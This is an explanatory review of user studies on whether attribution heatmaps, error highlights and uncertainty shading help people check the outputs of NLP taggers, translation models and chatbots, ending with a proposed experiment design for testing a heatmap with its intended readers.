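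In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 participants to judge whether a BERT model's answers were right. The model answered questions by picking a span out of a passage, which makes it the closest model here to a tagger. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, without knowing how many were wrong. Those who judged all eight correctly earned a small bonus.

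There were nine groups of at least 15 people, and five of them are relevant to heatmaps:

- scores from integrated gradients
- scores from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this kind of model
- highlights that other people had drawn to justify an answer
- a highlight on the answer and nothing else
- no highlighting

The two machine heatmaps showed only the 15 highest-scored words, which was about as many as people had highlighted.

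Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On average, people who saw no explanation were more accurate than people who saw relevance propagation, human highlights or explanations written by ChatGPT. People who saw integrated gradients had the highest accuracy but gave those heatmaps the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust.

With so few people in each group, the order of these averages could easily be due to chance, and the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The integrated gradients group also took significantly longer, which may explain its odd result. Perhaps the heatmaps looked so unhelpful that people gave up on them and read the passage.

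Across the study, people who trusted the model more, or found the explanations more satisfying, judged the answers less accurately. Pafla and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the model was right only 50% of the time, so some distrust helped people judge its answers. Most taggers in use are right much more often, so the result may apply less to them.

### Making a better final decision

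Suppose a reader checks a tagger's labels and corrects the ones that look wrong. The share of labels that are correct at the end is

final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of the tagger's labels that are right, a is the share of right labels that the reader accepts, and r is the share of wrong labels that the reader corrects. The table uses invented numbers for a heatmap that makes people more willing to accept any label.

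| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels corrected | Final accuracy if the tagger is 50% right | Final accuracy if the tagger is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the heatmap | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| With the heatmap | 98% | 40% | 69.0% | 92.2% |

The heatmap increases overreliance, which means accepting wrong predictions. Readers miss 60% of the errors instead of 40%. In a study where half the labels are wrong, this lowers final accuracy by 8.5 points. With a tagger that is right 90% of the time, final accuracy rises slightly, because readers also change fewer correct labels.

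Whether the heatmap is worth having also depends on how much harm a missed error does, which neither figure measures. If a missed error leaves a patient's name in a published document, the extra errors matter far more than the small gain. An experiment should therefore report a and r separately, so that a developer can calculate the result for the tagger's real accuracy.

Whether a heatmap appears to help people also depends on what it is compared with. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, describes two earlier reviews covering many kinds of explanation, neither of which found that explanations improved people's performance overall. One review found that people with explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people who saw only the model's prediction. If a study compares people who see a label and a heatmap with people who get no help,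 any improvement may have come from the label.

#### Good and bad highlights

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) studied highlights shown without any model's label. In their first experiment, 1,337 crowd workers made 14,085 judgements. Some decided whether a scientific paper's abstract described a study of older adults, others whether it described technology for online social contact, and others whether an Amazon review was about a book.

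The highlights came from earlier workers, who had marked the reasons for their own decisions. Two researchers sorted the highlights into useful ones and neutral or misleading ones. Workers then saw texts with no highlights, with all the earlier highlights combined, or with useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts.

Useful highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text in any of the three tasks. When all the highlights were useful, median accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.78 on the question about older adults and stayed at 0.67 and 0.94 in the other two tasks. Poor highlights reduced accuracy on Amazon reviews, where workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one with plain text.

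The benefit was speed. Useful highlights on every text cut the median time per Amazon review from 15.6 seconds to 9.5. In a second experiment with 255 workers and heavier workloads, highlights that were useful 83% of the time cut the median time per abstract by 44% in one version of the task and 34% in the other, without changing median accuracy.

Workers who saw only useless highlights decided faster than workers who saw a mix in which a third were useful. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that people learned to ignore highlights that were never useful. Heatmaps are more like the mix, because some highlight the decisive word and others don't, and readers can't tell in advance which will.

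A third experiment, with 1,035 workers, tested highlights chosen by three programs. Two selected sentences for a summary, and the third looked for the passage that answered the worker's question. Between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. None of the programs improved accuracy. When Ramírez and colleagues combined the workers' votes, each program led to a slightly lower F1 than plain text in all three tasks. On the Amazon reviews, for example, F1 was between 0.891 and 0.911 with highlights and 0.938 with plain text.

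People chose these highlights as evidence to help a person decide, whereas a faithful heatmap has to shade whatever the model used, even if it doesn't help the reader. In that respect, the highlights are a best case for a heatmap. If they save time but don't improve accuracy, attribution scores are unlikely to do much better.

### Liking the explanation

Helpfulness ratings are the easiest outcome to collect, but they can differ from how accurately people judge predictions. In Pafla's study, participants rated human highlights significantly more helpful than machine heatmaps, but they didn't judge the answers significantly better with the human highlights. They also rated a plain highlight on the model's answer about as helpful as the human highlights, although it contained no explanation.

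The most recent comparison, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), showed 166 people product reviews that a system had classified as genuine or fake. Each review came with two explanations, a heatmap from layer-wise relevance propagation and a short list of written reasons from a large language model. Each participant compared the two explanations for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (the heatmap is much better) to 2 (the written explanation is much better).

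| Quality | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Support for the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants clearly preferred written reasons, but this should be read as one finding rather than six. Satisfaction correlated with ease of understanding at about 0.99, and trust with decision support at about 0.96, so participants seem to have given the same overall judgement on several measures. The significance tests also treated the 996 comparisons as if each came from a different person, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are but wouldn't reverse a preference this strong.

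The decision-support rating is the most likely to mislead. Participants said written reasons would support their decisions better, but nobody measured whether those reasons helped them identify more fake reviews.

Fake reviews are also a difficult case for any heatmap. In one example, the reviewer says the product was a Christmas present for a daughter and later that it was a birthday present for a son. The contradiction makes the review suspicious, but shading each word separately can't show it. Naveed and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks of this kind, and note that highlights work better where individual words indicate the class, as in judging whether a review is positive.

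In their comments, many participants said the highlighted words seemed arbitrary, and one asked for a short note beside them explaining why they were relevant. A few preferred the heatmap because it was quicker to take in.

### Written explanations as an alternative

A written explanation can give a reason for a prediction, which shading can't, but that reason may be unrelated to how the model made the prediction. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, put those cues into a prompt, and had a language model classify the review and justify its own verdict. They used a second prompt to request a "convincing, trustworthy" version. They did not give the language model the detector's attribution scores, so the result explains why a person might find the review suspicious. It could be identical for two detectors that relied on completely different words.

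Feldhus and colleagues worked more directly from the scores, prompting GPT-3.5 with each word followed by its score in brackets and with instructions for interpreting the scores. They removed the predicted label and similar words from the output so that participants couldn't read off the answer.

Participants preferred these written explanations to heatmaps. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the explanations 5.9 for ease of understanding on reviews and 5.8 on news, compared with 4.4 and 5.0 for heatmaps. On reviews, they also predicted the model's label more accurately with the written explanations than with heatmaps. On news, they were slightly less accurate with the written explanations but still rated them more helpful. Even on the news stories where they guessed wrong, they rated the written explanations 5.1 for ease of understanding.

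This combination is worrying because GPT-3.5's explanations were sometimes wrong. One described "group" and "growth" as important when they had some of the lowest scores in the text. Another misquoted "good premise" from a review as "bad premise". Newer models probably make fewer copying mistakes, but they can still give a sensible reason for a score that has none, which is the more basic problem.

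Template sentences avoid this because software fills them directly from the scores. Participants found them about as easy to understand as heatmaps, slightly easier for reviews and slightly harder for news. They also found the template sentences quicker to read than the GPT-3.5 explanations, but less helpful than either those explanations or the heatmaps.

None of this shows that written explanations help people find errors. When Feldhus and colleagues asked eight participants whether the explanations had helped them detect wrong predictions, their average rating was 2.6 out of 5 for the template explanations and 3.0 for the GPT-3.5 ones.

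For a tagger, one template sentence under the heatmap is a reasonable compromise, such as "'Treaty' and 'Amman' favoured the place label, and 'signed' favoured the person label." It states the direction of each influence and can't include a word that had no effect. It doesn't explain why "treaty" mattered, because the scores don't contain that information, though the participants in both studies might find this unsatisfying.

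### How a heatmap can mislead

#### A sensible heatmap for a wrong label

In one example from Pafla's study, the question was what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the passage, his son took the title Khagan and extended it to his father after his death, but the model answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty". The heatmap highlighted "posthumously declared", just before the wrong answer. These words look like excellent evidence because the question is about a posthumous title, so a reader who checks whether they fit the question may never look at the sentence about "Khagan".

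Pafla and colleagues call this explanation confirmation bias, meaning that people compare the heatmap with their own idea of what is relevant and take a match as support for the answer. The same would happen if a tagger labelled a diplomat called Jordan as a place because of "treaty", which is a sensible clue even though the label is wrong.

There is evidence that readers can resist this to some extent. Participants in the same study rated explanations for wrong answers as less helpful and lower in quality than explanations for right ones, although nobody had told them which answers were wrong. So they often noticed a problem, but they may have noticed it by reading the passage, then marked down the explanation because they disagreed with the answer.

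#### Acceptance because there is an explanation

People may accept a label more readily when it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. Pafla and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations could make people more likely to accept a model's predictions, whether or not the predictions were right. Müller lists several studies of image heatmaps in which people agreed with the model more often without becoming more accurate. In one, medical experts who saw heatmaps diagnosed disease in some normal images.

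Increased agreement with the model is usually an improvement if the model is right more often than the person. It does harm only when the person would have caught an error. The effect also doesn't seem universal. Pafla and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the kinds of highlighting, including the one that marked only the answer. Participants in the fake-review study trusted a written explanation more than the heatmap, which many of them thought was arbitrary. A heatmap that looks arbitrary may not be persuasive enough to cause overreliance.

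#### Less attention to unshaded words

Shading draws readers' attention, so they may skip unshaded words. Müller describes a study of chess positions in which people tended to miss important features that the heatmap did not highlight. In the experiments by Ramírez and colleagues, workers spent only one to five seconds more on very long texts than on short ones, even when the long texts were over three times as long. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers relied more on the highlights when there was more to read.

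Misleading highlights seem to have lowered F1 sharply on the question about social technology. In the condition where two thirds of the highlights were useless, F1 was 0.178 on texts with misleading highlights, compared with 0.717 for plain text overall. But those texts are a small subset, and the pattern isn't consistent. F1 on texts with misleading highlights was 0.333 in the condition where no highlights were useful and 0.551 where two thirds were, so it fell least for the workers who had the most reason to trust the highlights.

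However, workers who saw only unhelpful highlights were not significantly less accurate in any of the three tasks than workers who saw plain text. People can apparently learn to look elsewhere if the highlights are bad often enough, but occasional failures are harder to learn from.

Another reason to keep the colour for negative scores in a tagger's heatmap is that readers can easily overlook a word left blank, such as "signed". The colour can't draw attention to evidence that the model didn't use, such as a sentence in the previous paragraph that introduces Jordan as a diplomat.

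### When benefits appear

Müller's review covers 68 user studies of heatmaps for images, 47 of which compared having a heatmap with having no explanation. Heatmaps had benefits in 26 of the 47, drawbacks in 14 and no detectable effect in 33. These numbers add up to more than 47 because one study could find a benefit in one condition and a drawback in another.

The task made more difference than the type of heatmap. Müller separates tasks that are about the model, such as predicting its output or finding a fault in it, from tasks that are about the image, such as deciding which bird it shows. Benefits were less common in tasks about the image. They also appeared in opposite places:

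| Task | Where benefits usually appeared |
|---|---|
| About the model | when its prediction was wrong |
| About the image | when its prediction was right |

A likely reason is that a strange heatmap helps someone studying the model find its faults. If a classifier recognises a boat by the water around it, the heatmap will highlight the water. This doesn't help someone who only wants to name the object. A heatmap helps them when it highlights the right part of the image, which happens mostly when the model is right and they need the least help.

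The evidence that heatmaps help is strongest for finding systematic faults. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a faulty classifier for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, though they did not fully reject the faulty ones. In interviews, professional developers said they used heatmaps to form and test ideas about which features a model relied on. But some stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples, so they could miss other faults or overestimate the first one.

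Small differences in the task can affect whether heatmaps help. Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in which people had to predict a classifier's output. Heatmaps helped when the classifier relied on a bias in its training images and when people had to learn how it told similar classes apart. They didn't help people understand why a classifier kept getting certain images wrong.

The counts show how often studies found an effect, not how large it was, and only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis. Most also used everyday photographs, where heatmaps are easier to judge than on text. A person can see at a glance that a heatmap highlights the water instead of the boat, but has to understand a sentence before noticing that a shaded word is an odd thing to rely on.

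### What carries over to taggers

These measurement problems apply to any model, and a developer has no reason to expect taggers to be exempt. People can like an explanation that doesn't help them, researchers can credit the heatmap with an effect that came from the label, and overreliance does more damage when the model is often wrong.

The size of any benefit is much less certain, because checking a tagger's labels is a different task. Ramírez and colleagues found faster decisions on abstracts and product reviews of at least several hundred characters. The treaty sentence has only six words, and anyone deciding whether Jordan is a country will read all of them, so a heatmap can't save much time there. A heatmap might save about as much time as in that study when the clue is far from the name, for example when a contract defines an abbreviation on its first page and the tagger labels it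 on the ninth. This only works if the tagger can process that much text at once.

People are also good at recognising ordinary names, so a reader who knows that Amman is a city can judge the model's label without a heatmap. Heatmaps can help more when readers are less sure of the right label, as with gene names or legal terms, but those readers are also less able to tell when a sensible-looking heatmap supports the wrong one.

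If the tagger misses a name and labels it O, nothing on the screen prompts the reader to open its heatmap, so readers will find the error only by reading the text. This problem didn't arise in Pafla's study, where the model always gave one answer per question and so there was always something to check.

Another gap in the evidence concerns errors in where a name starts or ends. Pafla and colleagues averaged the scores for the start and end of each answer into one heatmap. This was simpler for participants, but they could not see why an answer stopped where it did. Explaining a split like the one in "Golden State Warriors" takes several heatmaps, and no experiment described here tested whether people can use several at once.

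Checking every heatmap would also take too long. Participants in Pafla's study took about 22 minutes for eight answers, including the instructions and questionnaires. A long news article can contain dozens of names, and readers will leave most of the heatmaps unopened unless they have another way to tell which labels need a second look.

Developers are in a better position because they can collect the labels they know are wrong, open their heatmaps and look for a word that keeps turning up, such as a full stop or a job title. This resembles the fault-finding tasks in which image heatmaps were most useful. Some developers stopped at the first problem they found, so the next step should be to mask the suspicious word in a few hundred other sentences and count how many labels change.

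## When the model's labels are themselves the highlights

Some models mark words that are probably wrong. For example, a model that checks translations can shade likely errors, and one that checks a chatbot's answer can shade unsupported or uncertain statements. The shading is the model's output, so it is a label highlight, even if it looks exactly like a heatmap.

Suppose software translates the treaty sentence into Dutch as "Jordan ondertekende het verdrag in Amman". The Dutch name for the country is "Jordanië", so a Dutch reader would take "Jordan" for a person. An error tagger should shade "Jordan". A heatmap explaining that label would shade the words that led the tagger to assign it, perhaps "verdrag" (treaty) and "Amman", although neither is a translation error.

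Studies of error highlights can still show the designer of a heatmap how coloured words direct attention, how much work they add or save, and how far people rely on them. They can't show whether readers understand a model's reasons, because error highlights don't give any. In an error display, an uncoloured word is one the model found nothing wrong with, while in a heatmap it is one that had little influence on the label. People who skip uncoloured words in an error display may well skip them in a heatmap too, but a heatmap gives them no reason to believe that those words are correct.

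### Marking likely translation errors

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested error highlights with 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The texts were machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts.

The 42 translators had different jobs. Six corrected the translations at the start, and their edits became one of the sets of highlights. Twenty-four did the main editing task, and the other twelve judged the results. Each editor in the main task corrected 325 segments, about 6,800 source words, with one of four displays:

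- no highlights
- highlights from human edits, which marked text as a minor error if two of three earlier translators had changed it and as a major error if all three had
- highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on translation errors that people had annotated
- highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty, based on how much its word probabilities varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off

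XCOMET labels stretches of text as errors, which makes this the closest any reader study described so far comes to using a tagger.

Only three editors per language used each display. To make the groups comparable, Sarti and colleagues first timed everyone on a few practice documents and gave each group one fast, one average and one slow editor. After the main task, everyone edited a few more documents without highlights.

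#### Speed

No display made editors consistently faster. Editors who were fast in the practice session stayed fast whichever display they had. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it accounted for the individual editor and segment, but only 41% when it didn't.

The effect of highlights also varied with the subject of the text. Compared with their own speed on the later documents without highlights, two thirds of the editors were slower with highlights on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, by up to a factor of three. The biomedical comparison is shaky because the later documents included only two abstracts, totalling 257 words.

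Sarti and colleagues also write that highlights made the Italian editors significantly faster. However, their statistical model predicts editing time, and its terms for Italian editors with highlights are positive, which suggests longer editing times.

#### Edits and quality

The table shows the main results. "Errors left" is the average number of errors that the judges found in each editor's version of 148 segments. Before editing, these segments had 150 errors in Italian and 134 in Dutch.

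| | No highlights | Human edits | XCOMET | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text changed, Italian | 5% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Text changed, Dutch | 14% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Errors left, Italian | 98 | 44 | 99 | 119 |
| Errors left, Dutch | 101 | 120 | 134 | 84 |
| Planted errors edited | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Italian editors changed more than twice as much text with highlights of any kind as without them, while Dutch editors changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part, but each group had only three people, so the habits of a few individuals could also explain some of the difference.

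An editor might change marked text just because it is marked. To check whether the highlights pointed to real problems, Sarti and colleagues compared them with edits by people who had never seen them. In Italian, these people were 6 times as likely to change text inside the human-edit highlights as text outside them. The ratio was 3.5 for XCOMET, 2.8 for model uncertainty and 1.2 for random highlights. The Dutch ratios were lower but in the same order, at 2.6, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.1.

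The judges also rated each segment from 0 to 100, and those ratings differed little between displays. Error counts differed more clearly, but only for Italian, where fewer than half as many errors remained with highlights from human edits as with plain text. In Dutch, more errors remained with these highlights than with plain text.

#### Planted errors

Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for example by removing a "no", swapping numbers or corrupting an acronym. Editors corrected or changed 44% of these errors without highlights and 60% to 63% with them. This is the study's best evidence that highlights help, because an error like a missing "no" in a medical abstract is wrong whatever the editor's taste.

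Yet editors didn't always act on a marked error. The highlights based on model uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages and XCOMET's covered 62%, but editors changed 60% of the errors in both conditions.

#### What the editors thought

Most editors rated the highlights as reasonably accurate but not useful for speed or quality. Most also said the highlights hadn't influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would have missed, although the results for edits and planted errors suggest otherwise. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Only one of the six editors who used human-edit highlights said they made the job faster and easier.

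### Why more accurate highlights made little difference

The highlights from human edits were meant to show the most that better software could achieve. Their advantage over automatic highlights was modest, and editors didn't seem to notice it.

Part of the reason is what "accurate" means here. These highlights marked text that other translators had changed, and translators also change phrases that are merely awkward. A third translator may see nothing wrong with them. Editors left most of the marked text as it was, changing 37% of it in Italian and 26% in Dutch. (These figures count characters, so correcting a word's ending leaves most of the word "unchanged".)

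Professional editors also read the whole text and find many of the problems themselves. The sets of highlights overlapped by only 15% to 39%, yet the edits agreed by 73% on average across displays. Better-placed highlights can't help much if editors would have corrected those places anyway.

A highlight also marks where a problem may be, but not what it is. An editor who sees a marked medical term still has to look it up, while an awkward phrase in a social media post takes seconds to fix. Sarti and colleagues think this difference explains why highlights seemed to slow editors down on abstracts and speed them up on posts. They propose testing highlights that come with a suggested correction.

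The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from more accurate highlights, and the Italian error counts suggest there may be one. But it does show that accuracy alone doesn't make highlights useful to the people who use them. The same may be true of attribution heatmaps, so switching to a more faithful method may not help readers make better decisions.

### Shading uncertain words in a chatbot's answer

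Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it matters how finely a display shows uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with yes or no after reading a language model's answer, which was wrong for four of the eight. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. Each participant saw one of four displays:

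- the answer alone
- the answer with one uncertainty score, shown as a bar
- a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, each with its own score
- the answer with each word shaded red according to how improbable the model had found it

The last display is a form of confidence shading, not a heatmap.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
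|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Only word shading significantly changed how often participants agreed with the model, and it made them agree more. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between displays. With shaded words, participants accepted an estimated 88.6% of right answers, compared with 82.7% when they saw only the answer, but they also accepted 57.3% of wrong answers, compared with 51.7%. Since half the answers were wrong, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

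People who saw the diagram, however, searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw only the answer, and they reported relying on the model more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that they used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. The single score and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but word shading didn't.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of fineness, because the displays also differed in form and in how the software calculated the scores. The word shading used probabilities from the model's output, while the single score and the diagram used the model's own statements of its certainty. A word can be improbable just because the model could have used a synonym, so red shading doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful fact. A more reliable score for each word might have had a different effect.

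Some participants used the shaded words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise". A heatmap that gives every word some colour could get the same complaint.

### Marking fewer things and explaining the doubt

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights doubtful words, sentences and connections between statements in a long answer. It lists them beside the text in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

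The researchers compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They chose this display because it resembled existing factuality displays, including the one in Do and colleagues' *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025). Eighteen people used both tools, with a different text for each tool. They had to prepare the text for a teammate, could check only five items, and wrote a note about what remained uncertain.

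| | U-Lens | Sentence labels | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes | yes |
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of 5 | 0.13 | 1.75 | yes |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% | no |
| Quality of the final note (0–5) | 3.59 | 2.75 | yes |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 3.94 | 5.56 | yes |
| Frustration (1–7) | 2.61 | 3.83 | yes |

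U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but the study doesn't show that they then judged it more accurately. The study also didn't test plain text, so it doesn't show that either display is better than plain text. U-Lens differed from the sentence labels in several ways, so the benefit could come from the ranked list, the smaller highlights or the explanations.

In the interviews, 17 of the 18 participants said that the cards helped them identify what was in doubt, while eight complained of too much or repetitive information. One participant's objection to a bare label, which only marks a sentence as doubtful, was "but what exactly are you questioning?"

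The cards, like the written reasons in the fake-review study, don't explain how the model reached its score. A card might say that a location "might have been confused", which only tells the reader what to look up.

### False alarms and errors without a mark

An error tagger can fail by marking correct words or by leaving wrong ones unmarked. Suppose 10 words in a 200-word text are wrong, and the tagger marks 12 words, 6 of them correctly.

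| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Unmarked | 4 | 184 | 188 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Six of the tagger's 12 marks are false alarms, and 4 of the 10 errors have no mark. The tagger labels 190 of the 200 words correctly (95%), but a tagger that marked nothing would have the same accuracy. The useful figures for someone checking the text are precision, the share of marks that are correct (6 of 12), and recall, the share of errors that are marked (6 of 10).

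The lack of a mark is some evidence that a word is correct, since only 1 in 47 unmarked words is wrong, compared with 1 in 20 in the whole text. A reader who skips the unmarked words will still miss 4 errors.

Whether the marks help overall depends on how they change the reader's attention. If m is the share of marked errors that the reader finds and u is the share of unmarked errors, then

errors left = 6 × (1 − m) + 4 × (1 − u)

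Suppose a reader finds 70% of the errors in plain text and so leaves 3. With marks, the same reader finds 90% of the marked errors, and the result depends on what happens to the other four:

| Share of unmarked errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|
| 70%, as in plain text | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3.0 |
| 0%, because the reader checks only the marks | 4.6 |

In this example the marks do harm once the reader finds fewer than 40% of the unmarked errors.

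The developer can make the tagger mark more words, but this usually means more false alarms. If it marked 30 words and 9 of them were errors, it would miss only 1 of the 10 errors, but 21 marks would be false alarms. False alarms take time to check and can lead people to ignore the marks. Several translators in QE4PE complained that the highlighted words often weren't mistakes.

A real detector can have a similar balance. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that reads a language model's internal values, picks out factual statements in its answer and scores the uncertainty of each. Of the statements that people had checked, 18.6% were wrong. After the researchers set aside the 20% with the highest uncertainty, 10.5% of the rest were wrong. In a set of 1,000 such statements, marking the most uncertain 200 would mark 102 wrong statements and 98 correct ones,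 and leave 84 errors among the other 800. About half the marks would be false alarms, and 45% of the errors would be unmarked.

Some of these misses come from how the detector was trained. Its training labels came from asking the language model the same question 20 times and counting how often the other answers contradicted a statement. A false statement that the model repeats every time therefore gets a low uncertainty label. The absence of a mark then means that the model was consistent, but a reader could easily think somebody had checked the facts.

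### Do readers take unmarked text as checked?

Zhang and colleagues warn of "overreliance on unflagged spans", meaning too much trust in unmarked text. This risk is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it, because they measured the quality of the uncertainty scores and not how readers use them.

QE4PE offers some experimental evidence, although Sarti and colleagues didn't design it to answer this question. They report how much of the unmarked text editors changed. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for editors who saw highlights, and the second is for editors who worked on the same text without them.

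| | Human edits | XCOMET | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biomedical | 5% / 2% | 11% / 2% | 8% / 2% |
| Italian, social media | 13% / 4% | 18% / 6% | 14% / 7% |
| Dutch, biomedical | 5% / 8% | 6% / 9% | 7% / 8% |
| Dutch, social media | 7% / 15% | 8% / 17% | 11% / 17% |

The Dutch figures are consistent with editors treating unmarked text as already checked. The Italian figures show the opposite, as though the highlights had made editors suspicious of the whole translation. Even in Dutch, fewer changes don't necessarily mean more missed errors, since editors may have made fewer unnecessary changes. With highlights based on model uncertainty, Dutch editors changed less unmarked text than the group with plain text and still left fewer errors.

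The planted errors are a more direct test, but there are very few of them. XCOMET missed one, an addition to the original text, in both languages. All six editors without highlights dealt with it, but only three of the six with XCOMET's highlights did. XCOMET also missed a corrupted acronym in both languages, but more editors changed that one with highlights (two of six) than without (one of six).

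Participants in the U-Lens study described different reactions to unmarked text. One said that if U-Lens didn't mark a sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and another reported reading unmarked content less carefully. A third sometimes did extra work to check whether the tool had missed anything. These are self-reports, and Mei and colleagues don't report how many errors participants left in unmarked text.

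In the experiment with medical questions, people agreed with the model more often when its words were shaded, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured them. An answer with a few red words and many pale ones may look mostly certain, even if its central claim is wrong. The study didn't test this explanation, for example by asking people how much they trusted the pale words.

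So some readers probably treat unmarked text as checked, but the experiments don't show how common this is or when its harm outweighs the benefit of the marks. A study could settle much of this by planting errors in marked and unmarked words, then comparing how many of each kind readers find with and without the highlights.

Until then, the display should explain what an unmarked word means. For the 200-word example, the legend could read, "The model finds about 6 in 10 errors. Unmarked words may also be wrong." The figure has to come from tests on similar texts, because a tagger that finds 60% of errors in news may find far fewer in medical abstracts. None of these studies tested such a legend, and readers may ignore it after the first few pages.

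## Testing a heatmap with its intended readers

Suppose a law firm uses a tagger to find the people and places in its contracts, and clerks check the labels before anyone relies on them. The firm could run a small experiment with the clerks to find out whether a heatmap would help. It can't learn this from published studies, because none of them tested heatmaps of a tagger's labels.

### Setting up the test

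1. State the decision the heatmap should improve, in a form that can be counted. "The heatmap should help clerks find errors" is too vague. Schuff turns a similar claim into a measurement, a lower rate at which users accept incorrect predictions. The experiment also has to record how many right predictions people accept, because someone who rejects everything never accepts an error.
2. Recruit people who make that decision. At least 61.8% of the image studies that Müller reviewed used laypeople, and only 8.8% used experts in the subject of the images. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) recruited 47 trained tutors for a tutoring task and 48 people from an online panel. The tutors averaged 22 years of age and the others 39, so a difference between the groups needn't come from the training.
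3. Draw right and wrong predictions at random from the tagger's real output. Picking the most striking mistakes would make errors look easier to find than they are. If the tagger is right 95% of the time, 100 labels contain only about five errors, so the sample needs extra wrong ones. The designer can later reweight the results to the real error rate, although readers who meet many errors may become warier than they would be at work.
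4. Fix the display: the attribution method, target score, baseline, colour range, threshold and legend. Changing the threshold after seeing some of the answers would mean testing two heatmaps as if they were one.
5. Choose the comparisons and write down the analysis before collecting any answers. The checklist in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) also asks how the researchers selected the outputs, what training people get and what they see while judging.

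Readers should have the same text and reference material they use at work. If they check the contract and ignore the heatmap, that is a useful result.

### What each comparison isolates

In every version below, readers see the tagger's label. The difference between the real heatmap and each alternative answers a separate question.

| Shown with the label | What the comparison with the real heatmap isolates |
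|---|---|
| Nothing | The total effect of adding the heatmap |
| The same shades on random words | The effect of shading the right words, apart from the effect of having colour |
| Shades from another prediction | The effect of shades that belong to this particular label |
| The model's confidence | Whether scores for each word help more than one overall number |
| The same scores as bars or a sentence | The effect of the display, with the information unchanged |

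To produce random shades, the software can shuffle a sentence's scores among its words, which keeps the amount of colour the same. "The" might then get the 0.9 that belongs to "treaty". This control matters because colour alone can persuade people. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time. People followed the classifier's label 78.7% of the time with a real heatmap and 73.4% with random highlighting. Agreement was significantly higher with random highlighting than with the label alone, so part of the heatmap's effect did not depend on which words it marked.

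Random shades often look absurd, so readers may dismiss them at a glance. Shades from another prediction are harder to dismiss. For example, a test can show the heatmap for "Amman" under the label of "Jordan", with "in" as the darkest word and the scores of both names hidden. If readers judge the label of "Jordan" as well with these shades as with its own, they aren't using anything in the heatmap that is specific to that label. In an image study that Müller describes, people predicted a classifier's output less accurately with maps computed without the classifier than with no map. Both controls show false explanations, so researchers should tell participants about them afterwards.

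Showing the model's confidence is a simple alternative to showing a heatmap. According to Müller, adding an image heatmap to a confidence score sometimes improved performance, sometimes made no difference and once did harm. Finding out which happens with a tagger requires showing some readers both the score and the heatmap. Telling readers the model's overall accuracy can also help them as much as a heatmap does. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people were right 61.9% of the time with the label alone, 72.5% with the label and heatmap, and 74.6% with the label and a line saying that the classifier was about 87% accurate.

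Lai and Tan found that people followed a model's label more when a line stated that the model was only 50% accurate than when there was no such line. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the increase. For a tagger, "labels with this score are right about 8 times in 10" is therefore safer than "confidence: 0.80", if tests support the figure.

A display tested against a heatmap should contain the same information. If it is a written reason that adds new facts, any benefit could come from those facts rather than from the format. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) kept the information the same in a maze task, where some people saw the model's proposed path drawn on the maze and others read it as a list of directions such as "left, left, up".

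Few teams can run all five comparisons. The two most worth keeping are those with the label alone and with random shades, because a heatmap that does no better than either is of little use.

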